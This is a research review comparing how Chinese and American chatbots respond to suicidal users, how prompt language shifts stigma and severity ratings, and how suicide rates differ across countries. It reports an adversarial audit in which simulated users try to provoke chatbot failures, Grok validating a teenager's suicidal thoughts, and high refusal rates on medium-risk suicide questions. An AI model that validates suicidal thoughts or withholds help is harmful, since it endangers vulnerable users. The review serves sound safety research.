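The tests that feature DeepSeek most prominently used models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. DistressBench, from October 2026, is more current and includes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Meta's Muse models took the first three places and its Llama came last, so every Chinese model scored between 41.2% and 80.6%. Neighboring models often scored too closely to rank reliably, with statistically significant differences in only 11 of the 24 pairs.

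Recognizing danger is no longer the main difficulty for most of these models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still left out a resource or safety step that the clinician wanted. But in a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% included some route to human help, and 77% of the final replies named a crisis line or emergency service. The models' written explanations included a justification for the omission in 39.4% of cases, and Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the clinicians were right. Their criteria assume American crisis services, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would give the right crisis number in Poland or China.

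American models also led another large test, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which ran 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best on the parts about risk. Nearly all the models were good at supportive conversation. They differed most on risk exploration (whether they asked about the danger and the person's circumstances), with scores from 22.1 to 93.1. Adding instructions to act more like a therapist helped mainly the weaker models, which is another reason two tests of the same model can disagree.

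Vowels and colleagues also describe SIM-VAIL, an auditing framework that Weilnhammer and colleagues published in 2026. It tests nine chatbots with 30 simulated users who try to provoke a failure within ten turns, and it ends the conversation once the chatbot fails. Clinicians helped calibrate the automated scoring. An audit like this is good at finding weaknesses, but its failure rates shouldn't be compared with those from ordinary conversations, where users aren't trying to provoke a failure.

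Products from the same country still differ in ways that matter to users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated a conversation in which a teenage girl had suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. Grok gave her crisis lines, which would have earned full marks on a checklist that looked only for a hotline, but it also validated the thoughts.

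### Refusal, referral and framing by country

If nationality had a strong effect, Chinese and American models should form separate groups. They mostly overlap.

| Measure | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, *Between Help and Harm* (out of 5) | 4.55 to 4.94 | 4.92 |
| Harmful replies, *Between Help and Harm* | 0.26% to 2.79% | 0.51% |
| Overall score, Santos and colleagues (out of 1) | Below 0.5 to 0.88 | 0.60 |
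| Specific resources, Santos and colleagues (out of 1) | 0 to just below 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PsyCrisis (out of 5) | 3.25 | 1.25 to 3.86 |
| DistressBench | 41.2% to 88.4% | Between 41.2% and 80.6% |

A Chinese model beat all the American ones on only two of these measures, specific resources and PsyCrisis, and the lead on specific resources may depend on a single reply. Several rows also contain only one Chinese model. If DeepSeek had done much better or worse than every other model, it would have been impossible to tell whether this was because it was built in China or because of something specific to DeepSeek.

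The tests support a narrow developer effect. Models from different companies respond differently to identical English prompts, sometimes dramatically, as Grok's self-harm results show. But Meta's two models differed more from each other than most companies' models differed from other companies' models, so knowing the developer tells a user less than knowing the specific model.

Two Chinese models do look alike in how often they refuse. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports how often models directly answered 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. For medium-risk questions, DeepSeek V3 answered 15.6% directly and Kimi K2 19.4%, while three versions of GPT-5 answered between 62% and 69%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered only 12.8%, so a low rate doesn't require Chinese regulation. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI chose to answer more of these questions than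 the other companies did. It's unclear which choice is better, since a direct answer may inform one person and endanger another.

The models are most alike in their referrals. When Santos and colleagues sent a message from someone who meant to end his life, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 and Llama all recommended a friend, a family member or a mental health professional, in nearly the same words. These replies don't support the idea that Chinese models send people to their families and American models send them to doctors, but they were all in English, and the user hadn't mentioned any trouble at home.

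The tests provide the least evidence about how models frame a user's distress. DistressBench penalizes moralizing, and the median model met 98.2% of the criteria on it, so models seem to scold suicidal users rarely. But none of the scoring rules described here records whether a reply treats despair as an illness, a family problem or the result of hardship. Two replies could give the man who lost his job opposite explanations of what was wrong and receive the same grade. The tests also do not report separate results for users who blame officials for their despair, like the man whose house was demolished, so it is still unknown whether Chinese models steer such conversations away from the cause.

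## How the language of the prompt changes a model's judgment

DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models differ in developer, training text, size and age, so a gap between their scores could have many causes. Researchers can rule out several of these by giving one model the same content in two languages. The developer and the trained model stay the same in this paired design, so a consistent difference between the answers is an effect of language.

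Tests suggest that the same chatbot might rate the distress of the man who lost his job as less serious if he described his situation in Chinese rather than English, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### Stigma and severity in English and Chinese

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The study began with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma in people. Each item asks for a numerical rating, such as how strongly the respondent agrees that depression is a sign of personal weakness. Xu and Hu put every item to each model 100 times in each language.

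| What the score measures | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the public devalues former patients | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Own attitudes to people with mental illness | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Reactions to described cases | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Belief that the public stigmatizes depression | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
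| Own attitudes to depression | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| Shame about seeking help | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Health professionals' attitudes | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

*Higher numbers mean more stigma. The scales have different ranges, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.*

Thirteen of the 14 comparisons show more stigma in Chinese, and the other is a tie. GPT-4o's largest gap was in shame about seeking help, at 1.09 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention. Qwen3's gap on the same scale was 0.27. For health professionals' attitudes, the gaps were 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Qwen3.

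Xu and Hu report that all the gaps except the tie are statistically significant, but they appear to have counted every repeated answer as a separate observation. They set the models to give the most predictable answer each time, so 100 repetitions of a ten-item questionnaire contain little more information than ten answers. In a rough calculation that counts each item once, only GPT-4o's gap in shame about seeking help remains significant. The gaps' consistent direction is better evidence than the significance tests. It mostly held when Xu and Hu allowed the answers to vary more, though GPT-4o's small gap in attitudes to people with mental illness reversed.

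Also, two of the scores measure the model's estimate of what "most people" believe, rather than its own prejudice. So a higher score in Chinese may accurately describe Chinese society, where research on people has found more stigma. GPT-4o averaged 1.55 in Chinese for its own attitudes to depression, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). It rejected the stigmatizing statements in both languages, slightly less firmly in Chinese.

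Xu and Hu then tested the models on two practical tasks. In one, the models read interviews about Avery, a fictional person with depression, and decided whether each conversation was stigmatizing. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatizing conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 caught 54.7% and 44.1%. When either model labeled a conversation stigmatizing, it was right about 93% of the time in both languages, so Xu and Hu conclude that the models apply a stricter threshold for that label in Chinese.

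One of their own checks complicates that conclusion. When they removed the instruction to act as a competent annotator, the models' positive labels also became less reliable in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's were right 83% of the time in Chinese and 93% in English. A stricter threshold should make a model miss more cases without making its positive labels less reliable, so this result looks more like poorer skill.

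In the other task, the models rated the depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 18.5% of the posts in English and 21.7% in Chinese. For Qwen3, the figures were 12.4% and 15.4%. Both models overestimated far more often than they underestimated in both languages. But the shift toward lower ratings in Chinese was greatest for moderate and severe posts, where underestimating is most dangerous.

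However, the English and Chinese instructions for this task defined the severity levels differently. The English version lists "clear suicidal ideation" as a sign of severe depression. The Chinese version lists clear suicidal intent, a plan or recent self-harm as signs of severe depression, and "mild suicidal thoughts" as a sign of moderate depression. A model that followed both versions perfectly could therefore rate the same post severe in English and moderate in Chinese. Xu and Hu repeated the test with a second translation of the posts, and again without the opening description of the model's role, but they kept these definitions both times. Some of the apparent underestimation may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

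### Language and stated nationality

A prompt in Chinese might lower a rating because the model infers that the user is Chinese. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, tested this by varying the language and the stated country separately. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 that a friend had complained of poor concentration and low energy. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

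| Average rating | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommending a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

Setting the conversation in China raised GPT-4o's rating of depression by about two points, while writing in Chinese lowered it by about one and a half. The language evidently did not work as just another way of specifying China. DeepSeek was less likely to suggest a therapist when the conversation was in Chinese or set in China, and the language had the largest effect when the friends lived in China.

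These results call for some caution because all 800 ratings concern one short message. DeepSeek also gave exactly 40 for depression every time the prompt was in Chinese, which looks more like a stock answer than an assessment. Jia and colleagues told the models to answer like people who had grown up in the stated country, so a model that recommended a therapist less often may have been imitating assumed local attitudes.

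Tests outside mental health also find that language and nationality have different effects. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) covers 600 questions about interpersonal advice in 12 languages. Asking a model to write in a language changed its tone differently from asking it to adopt a persona, and the size of the effect varied by model. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that switching a model from English to Chinese tended to raise its scores for loyalty and respect for authority and lower its scores for fairness and emotional stability.

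Prompting a model in Chinese doesn't reliably make it better at representing Chinese people's opinions. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), researchers asked models to predict Chinese respondents' survey answers. Chinese prompts improved the predictions on a few issues, such as capitalism, but not overall. They gave DeepSeek-V3 little advantage on most issues.

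### Do models know how depression varies?

A language effect would be easier to defend if it reflected real differences in how people experience distress. Clinicians have often found that depressed patients in East Asia report more bodily symptoms, such as fatigue, while Western patients emphasize mood. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models reproduce this pattern. They gave each model the persona of a depressed American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian person and had it choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of which were bodily.

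With English prompts, the models reproduced the pattern in only three of 30 settings, each a combination of a model, a number of symptoms and a way of wording the prompt. Fatigue and low mood dominated the answers almost regardless of nationality. When the prompt left out nationality, the answers were no closer to those for Western personas than to those for Eastern ones, which is some evidence against the idea that these models default to a Western patient.

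Sakai and colleagues then wrote the prompts for the Japanese, Chinese and Indian personas in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. This brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 settings, the number expected by chance. Only DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant, and GPT-4o moved away from the pattern in every setting. The DeepSeek model tested was a small version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's output, so its results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's main chatbot.

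When prompted in English, the models almost never chose suicidal thoughts as a symptom, and they rarely did so in the other languages. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage models from mentioning suicide. If so, that training could make a model worse at recognizing the symptom that matters most in a crisis.

### What 12.8% agreement measures

A model's safety training may not carry over to languages that have less text to learn from than English and Chinese. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts that native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Odia. GPT-4o then labeled each reply safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A given model's replies to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

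Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe this as identical prompts producing different judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That makes the problem sound worse than it is, because one odd label among the 12 counts as disagreement. If each language version independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). A user who switched from Hindi to Tamil would see a different judgment far less often than 90% of the time.

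The labeling also adds disagreement. The definition of "safe" includes appropriate refusals, but refusals also have a separate label, so a model could behave identically in two languages and still receive different labels. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well, and a single wrong label out of 12 is enough to produce a mismatch.

The nine categories include caste, religion, health misinformation, harmful instructions and harmless questions, but none concerns suicide. The results therefore don't measure how often a suicidal user would get a worse reply in Odia than in Hindi. This is still worth checking, because replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often ambiguous or refusals, while those in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe.

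### Translation and older models

A paired design assumes that the two language versions of a prompt mean the same thing. Xu and Hu used software to translate their posts and interviews from English, had GPT-4.1 check that the meaning was preserved, and inspected a sample themselves. Even a translation that preserves the meaning may read less like something a distressed person would write than the original does.

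In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of translation by translating posts about depression and suicidal thoughts from six languages into English and back again. They measured performance with F1, a score that combines how many cases a model catches with how often its positive labels are right. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's F1 for detecting suicidal thoughts fell from 0.84 to 0.77 in Spanish and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Portuguese. Xu and Hu's F1 gap between English and Chinese was 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Qwen3, so translation could plausibly account for much of it.

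The comparison isn't exact, because two translations distort a text more than one does. Raihan and colleagues' results are also unusually regular for real measurements. Llama 3.2's score fell by exactly 0.18 in 20 of 24 comparisons. Most of the gaps Xu and Hu found remained when they used a second translation, which is somewhat reassuring. But GPT-4o's excess of underestimated posts in Chinese shrank from 43 against 11 to 24 against 15.

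A better test would use messages originally written in each language. Researchers could translate the Chinese messages that Cai and colleagues already have into English, and translate an equal number of English messages into Chinese. If awkward translation were the problem, models would do worse on the translated version of each set.

The age and size of the models tested also limit the findings. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, and four of the five models that Sakai and colleagues analyzed were small enough to run on a good home computer. Newer models may have smaller gaps between languages if the cause is poor command of a language, but not necessarily if the cause is that models learned different attitudes from the text in each language.

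### From a rating to a reply

A model's answers to a stigma questionnaire could easily differ from its replies to a suicidal user. On the questionnaire, it can give only a number, without explanation. It answers the user in several sentences, and its developer has trained it specifically for that situation. When Jia and colleagues described someone who was tired and distracted, DeepSeek-V3 rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist in Chinese at only 46 out of 100. In the test by Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek suggested outside help in 88% of its replies to Chinese messages from people in crisis. The language of the prompt may therefore matter most when distress is too mild to trigger the usual crisis reply.

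There is little direct evidence on how the prompt's language changes a model's replies. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude's answers to an emotional-support prompt in six languages. Claude asked directly about self-harm and recommended professional help in all six, but it named a crisis line only in German, so an Italian or Spanish user would have had to look for one. A stigma scale would not have detected this difference, which may matter more to the user than a half-point change in the attitudes it measures. The difference comes from a single prompt, so it may not be typical.

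*Please Reach Out* (2026) supplies a more suitable measure. It counts how often models respond to disclosures of distress by referring users to mental health professionals, other healthcare professionals or helplines. Researchers could run that test in two languages alongside the stigma scales. If the models whose stigma scores changed more between languages also changed more in how often they made referrals, the scales would be a useful warning sign. Otherwise, the scales would mainly measure how models fill in questionnaires.

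Xu and Hu's severity task is closer to what classifiers do when they trigger crisis banners and alerts. If the same underestimation occurred there, about three more people in every hundred might fall below the threshold for a banner or alert when they wrote in Chinese. The chatbot's reply could be equally kind in both languages, and the user would not know that a banner was missing.

### Four possible causes

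If a real difference remains after researchers fix the translations, it might come from the training text, post-training, regulation or a lack of skill in one language, each of which would leave different evidence.

If the training text is responsible, the difference should already be present in the base model, before post-training, and in both American and Chinese models, since both learn from Chinese writing. Researchers could also compare prompts in Simplified characters, standard in mainland China, with prompts in the Traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The language is nearly the same, but the writing a model learns from in each script comes largely from different societies. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) makes this comparison for political topics and includes an example in which ChatGPT described the Uyghur people differently in the two scripts.

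A difference caused by post-training, by contrast, would be absent from the base model and would vary by company. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on disputes between countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was nearly neutral about China before post-training and favored it by about 18 to 1 afterward. Six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's country or region.

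Bladon and Bent's figures suggest that much of the language effect arises before post-training. In their base models, switching from English to Chinese moved the average score toward China by 0.32 on their log-odds scale. After post-training, the average shift was 0.52, but the increase was not statistically significant. If attitudes to mental illness followed the same pattern, the developer effect would come mainly from post-training, and much of the language effect would come from the text used to train the base models. But companies and governments have obvious preferences about geopolitics, so the pattern may not carry over to depression.

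Regulation is harder to isolate because it can act through either of these or through an app's filters. It can also affect models built by foreign companies. According to Fortune (2026), researchers found that GPT-4o's answers in Chinese were more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English ones 84% of the time. OpenAI isn't subject to Chinese censorship, but it trains on text that Chinese censors have shaped. A model could pick up a government's view of suicide in the same way, even if its developer wasn't following any rule.

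In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu show how to narrow down the cause. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused no more than 2.8% of the time. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. A general difference in skill or training should have affected the answers to those questions too. An equivalent test for suicide would compare how models respond to a user who blames officials for his despair and to one who blames a private employer.

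Finally, a model may just be worse at reading one language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) separates skill from thresholds by measuring how well a system ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, regardless of the cutoff. If a model ranked severe posts above mild ones equally well in both languages but gave lower labels in Chinese, a developer could correct the problem by simply adjusting the threshold. If it ranked posts less well in one language, it would need better training. The study covers hate speech, and two of the three researchers work for a company called Tuteliq. In their tests, more capable systems did better in nine of 11 languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, so general progress may leave some users no safer.

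### A test that could separate them

A study could distinguish these causes by varying the developer, the language, the form of the product and the date. Testing six companies, three from each country, in two languages, on both an app and a raw model, before and after a new rule, would give 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The study could also test base models from the companies that publish them.

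Researchers have tried most of these comparisons on political subjects, but few on mental health.

| Comparison | Studies of mental health | Studies of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, English and Chinese | Xu and Hu; Jia and colleagues | Pan and Xu; Bladon and Bent |
| Different developers, same language | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and co-authors in English; Cai and colleagues in Chinese | Pan and Xu |
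| Developer and language together | Xu and Hu and Jia and colleagues, with one model from each country | Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* |
| Base and post-trained model | None of the studies above | Bladon and Bent |
| App and raw model | None of the studies above | *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) |
| Before and after a rule | None of the studies above | Pan and Xu, with one early model |

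China Media Project asked Chinese apps the same questions in two languages but did not test the raw models, so its results cannot separate the app's effects from the model's. The political studies suggest that either can restrict answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* attributes the Gemini app's high refusal rate to its safety filters, while Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, cite research that traced political censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model's weights, which means the censorship would remain without the app.

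Yang and colleagues also found that across four generations of Qwen models that interpret images, refusals fell while answers that repeated the government's account became more common. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were becoming more open. The equivalent mistake in evaluating crisis replies would be to count hotline numbers without checking whether the model had treated a complaint about officials as a problem with the user's mood.

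Dates provide the most direct evidence about regulation, but only if there is something to compare. Pan and Xu found that ChatGLM, based on a version from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less often than the later Chinese models. It was also a different company's product, so the rules may not be the reason. China's companion Measures offered a better opportunity. They clearly cover ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, but may not cover its general chatbot, Doubao. Researchers could have measured how much Maoxiang's crisis replies changed and subtracted the change in Doubao's over the same period:

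effect of the rule ≈ (Maoxiang after − Maoxiang before) − (Doubao after − Doubao before).

The subtraction removes the effect of improvements that ByteDance made to both products for other reasons. It would also hide part of the rule's effect if ByteDance responded by changing a model that the two apps share. The "before" test would have to predate the published draft of December 2025, since companies began to adjust before the Measures took effect. Maoxiang's replies from that time are available only if someone saved them, because users can't run an old version of an app. Old weights are still available for some models, but testing them leaves out the staff and alert systems that the Measures most directly affect.

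Researchers also have time to record how American chatbots respond to simulated teenagers, in English and other languages, before most of the duties in California's Adam's Law begin on July 1, 2027.

Such a study would also need human judges who read both languages. GPT-4o scored the replies in PsyCrisis and IndicSafe, but Xu and Hu found that it misses more stigma in Chinese than in English. If it is also more lenient toward Chinese replies, its scores could hide the difference the study is meant to measure.

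## What suicide research across countries shows

Tests can show that a model's reply changes with the developer or the language, but not which reply would help the user more. That depends partly on who dies by suicide, what led up to their deaths and what help they could reach. These factors differ between countries, sometimes enough that a rule for recognizing danger could work in one country and fail in another.

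### Rates in six countries

WHO (2026) released health estimates for 2000 to 2023 on October 2. The table gives WHO's suicide rates for 2023 beside its earlier estimates for 2000 and 2021, which appear in Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021*.

| Country | 2000 | 2021 | 2023 | Men, 2023 | Women, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 34.8 | 13.6 |
| India | 17.4 | 12.6 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 11.6 |
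| United States | 10.0 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| Japan | 18.2 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| China | 16.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 6.0 |

*Deaths per 100,000 people per year, standardized for age. The 2023 figures come from a newer release than the others.*

South Korea's suicide rate is nearly three times China's, so there is no typical East Asian level. Across the Asia-Pacific region, OECD figures for 2021 put South Korea's rate at twelve times Armenia's. China's rate was well above the American rate in 2000 but less than half of it in 2021.

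The apparent rise in China between 2021 and 2023 probably reflects a change in WHO's data or methods rather than a real increase. WHO's global figure also went up between the two releases, from 8.8 to 10.3, and suicide is unlikely to have risen by a sixth worldwide in two years.

Age standardization removes differences in suicide rates that arise only because one population is older than another. Suppose that in two countries 5 of every 100,000 people under 60 die by suicide each year, and 20 of every 100,000 people over 60. If 10% of the first country's people are over 60, its crude rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 per 100,000. If 30% of the second country's people are over 60, its crude rate is 9.5, even though the risk at any given age is the same in both countries. Statisticians therefore apply each country's age-specific rates to one standard population. If 15% of that population is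 over 60, both countries get 7.25. In South Korea, standardization lowers the 2021 rate from 26.0 to 20.6.

Men die by suicide more often than women in all six countries, but the male-to-female ratio is about 1.7 in China and 1.6 in India, compared with 3.6 in the United States. Age patterns differ too. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths from every cause in 204 countries and territories. East Asia (mostly China) had the highest rate of any region among women over 70, at 30.9 per 100,000, and South Asia had the highest among women aged 10 to 29, at 11.6. The average age at death by suicide in East Asia rose from 45 in 1990 to 59 in 2021.

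A chatbot shouldn't give much weight to a user's nationality because of these figures. About one person in 4,300 dies by suicide each year in South Korea and one in 12,500 in China. Before a user says anything, the risk is very low in either country, and what the user says is far better evidence than nationality. Age deserves more attention. The American laws and lawsuits mostly concern teenagers, and a model tuned on teenagers' messages might respond badly to a 75-year-old Chinese widow who says she has become a nuisance to her son.

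### Deaths that the figures miss

Only 86 of the 183 countries in WHO's 2021 estimates had death records good enough to use directly, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. WHO used statistical models to estimate rates for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Poor records are a problem for every cause of death, and WHO's *world health statistics 2026 a visual summary* estimates that only about a fifth of deaths in 2023 have meaningful information on the cause. Suicides are also harder to record because families may be ashamed of them and some countries treat a suicide attempt as a crime. Officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent.

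In death records for 2015, 303,541 deaths were attributed directly to suicide. Weaver and colleagues reclassified another 75,149 deaths as suicides, an increase of 25%. Most of these had been recorded as deaths of undetermined intent.

Errors of this size could change some but not all of the comparisons in the table. If the other countries' figures are right, China's true rate would have to be a fifth higher than WHO's estimate to match Britain's, which is quite possible. It would have to be two-thirds higher to match the American rate and almost three times as high to match South Korea's.

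Shame leads some families to report a suicide as an accident, and it may also keep people from mentioning suicide in conversation. Someone from such a family might instead tell a chatbot that he wants to sleep and not wake up. A model that responds only to explicit statements of suicidal intent would then do worst where stigma is strongest, and official figures would be least likely to show the failure there.

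### Why China's rate fell

The suicide rate in East Asia fell from 21.1 per 100,000 in 1990 to 7.2 in 2021, the largest decline of any region in the Global Burden of Disease study. The rate fell by 73% among women and 58% among men. Researchers usually attribute the decline to a mix of pesticide controls, the move to cities and changes in women's lives.

Pesticides figured in an estimated 62% of Chinese suicides in the late 1990s, according to *Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people, particularly females*. Their effect is easiest to see by splitting the suicide rate into two parts:

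suicide rate = attempts per 100,000 people × share of attempts that are fatal.

*Relationship of the high proportion of suicidal acts involving ingestion of pesticides* found that rural Chinese women made 81.5 medically serious suicide attempts per 100,000 a year, a rate similar to or below those reported elsewhere. This contradicts many writers' explanation that hard lives caused the high suicide rate among these women, which would mean that they attempted suicide unusually often. But about 10% of their attempts were fatal, compared with 1% to 5% among women in rich countries, and the study attributes the difference to pesticides. These figures imply about 8 deaths per 100,000 a year. If only 3% of the same attempts had been fatal, there would have been about 2.4 deaths, or 70% fewer.

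China restricted and then banned several of the most dangerous pesticides. *Impact of pesticide regulations on mortality from suicide by pesticide in China* compared the trend in deaths before and after new rules in 2008, 2012 and 2016. Suicides fell over the whole period, mostly because fewer people died by pesticide, and the decline was steepest after the 2016 ban. But it is hard to credit the bans with the whole decline, because in this study it was larger in cities, where fewer people keep farm chemicals. *The long-term changing patterns of suicide mortality in China* also describes a persistent decline starting in 1987, two decades before the 2008 ban.

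Urbanization could account for much of that earlier decline. The urban share of China's population grew from 26% in 1990 to 56% in 2015. *Temporal Trends of Suicide Mortality in Mainland China* points out that people in cities are closer to emergency care and less likely to have pesticides at home. This explanation partly overlaps with the pesticide explanation, because a family that leaves its farm loses access to the chemicals whether or not the government bans them.

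The effect of changes in women's lives is harder to test. Young rural women had some of the largest declines in suicide, and many of them left for city jobs that gave them their own income and some distance from quarrels at home. *How marital events explain the suicide rate among Chinese* notes that women's suicide rate went from above men's to below it. This fits both the idea that independence made women less desperate and the pesticide explanation, since pesticides kept at home had so often made women's attempts fatal. Counting attempts as well as deaths over those years would help distinguish the two explanations.

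The best outside evidence on China's decline comes from Sri Lanka. Pesticides accounted for around 80% of Sri Lanka's suicides in the mid-1990s, and the country banned the most dangerous ones over several decades. Its suicide rate fell from 40.0 in 2000 to 13.9 in 2021, although it urbanized far less than China. This makes it likely that reduced access to pesticides, through bans or migration, was a large part of China's decline too. Pesticide access can't be the only cause of high rates, since South Korea also banned a dangerous pesticide and still has the highest rate of the six countries.

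Money probably mattered as well. *Elderly suicide trends in the context of transforming China, 1987–2014* reports that suicide among older Chinese people fell by 60.6% over that period, when the country had few suicide prevention programs. It suggests that better pesticide control, cheaper rural health care and money sent home by children working in cities contributed.

The equivalent problem in the United States is guns. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that firearms accounted for 57% of American suicides in 2025, up from 50% in 2015. Firearm suicides reached their highest level while suicides by other means continued to fall.

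A chatbot can do on a small scale what banning a product does. It can ask whether the person has anything nearby that they might use to hurt themselves, and encourage them to move away from it or have someone else keep it for now. It can do this without discussing methods, and the advice is as useful in Ohio as in rural Hunan. Yet a model could get full marks on the five-behavior checklist from Santos and colleagues without raising the subject.

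### Reconstructing a death

Death records don't show whether someone was mentally ill. Researchers try to find out through a psychological autopsy. They interview relatives and others who knew the person about mood, sleep, drinking, money, quarrels and earlier suicide attempts, then judge whether the person would have met the criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis. In many studies, they also collect the same information about people who died in other ways or are still alive, to see which problems were more common before a suicide.

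Western studies have usually found a diagnosable disorder in the great majority of people who died by suicide. In a national study in China, Michael Phillips and colleagues (2002) compared suicides with deaths from other injuries and found a disorder in a clearly smaller majority of the suicides. Depressive symptoms still strongly predicted suicide, but so did earlier attempts, severe stress and a serious quarrel in the last days of life.

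Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that 90 of every 100 people who die by suicide in a Western country had a mental disorder, compared with 60 of every 100 in China. This difference matters if a model recognizes risk only from signs of mental illness.

| Share of disorders the model can detect from messages | Missed per 100, Western country | Missed per 100, China |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 40 |
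| Two-thirds | 40 | 60 |
| Half | 55 | 70 |

If a model could detect every disorder, the rule would miss four times as many people in China. No model can, and many people never describe their symptoms. If the model detected only half of the disorders, the rule would miss most people in both countries, and the difference between them would matter much less than the rule itself. The man who lost his job mentions no symptoms. A model avoids the problem by responding to what he says about dying or being a burden, without first deciding whether he is ill.

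Under the same assumptions, a reply telling every suicidal user that their thoughts are a symptom of depression would be wrong for at least 10 in 100 people in the Western country and 40 in 100 in China. It would be wrong for more people if some of the disorders were something other than depression.

### Is the gap real?

Some of the gap could come from the method. A Chinese family may be unwilling to tell a stranger that a dead daughter was mentally ill, or may remember headaches and tiredness that an interviewer doesn't recognize as depression. Researchers may also have used a stricter threshold for diagnosis in China, and whether the diagnoses are valid there at all is disputed separately. In the West, the method can instead overcount mental illness. An interviewer who knows that a man died by suicide may see illness in ordinary sadness, and grieving parents may prefer an illness to other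 explanations. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably diagnose a dead person from other people's memories.

Weaver and colleagues note that mental disorders raise the risk of suicide everywhere, but that the size of the effect varies with the population and the study's methods. *Factors associated with suicidal behaviors in mainland China* (Li, Li and Cao, 2012) pooled earlier studies because their results had been inconsistent and inconclusive.

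Researchers can avoid relying on relatives' memories by interviewing people while they are alive and then tracking who dies by suicide. *Factors associated with suicide risk among Chinese adults* asked 512,715 people about their physical and mental health and followed them for almost ten years on average. In that time 520 died by suicide, about one in a thousand, and 80% of them lived in rural areas, although half of the study's ten sites were urban. Hindsight can't distort answers given in advance, but the interviews can miss later changes, such as someone becoming severely depressed or losing everything years afterwards.

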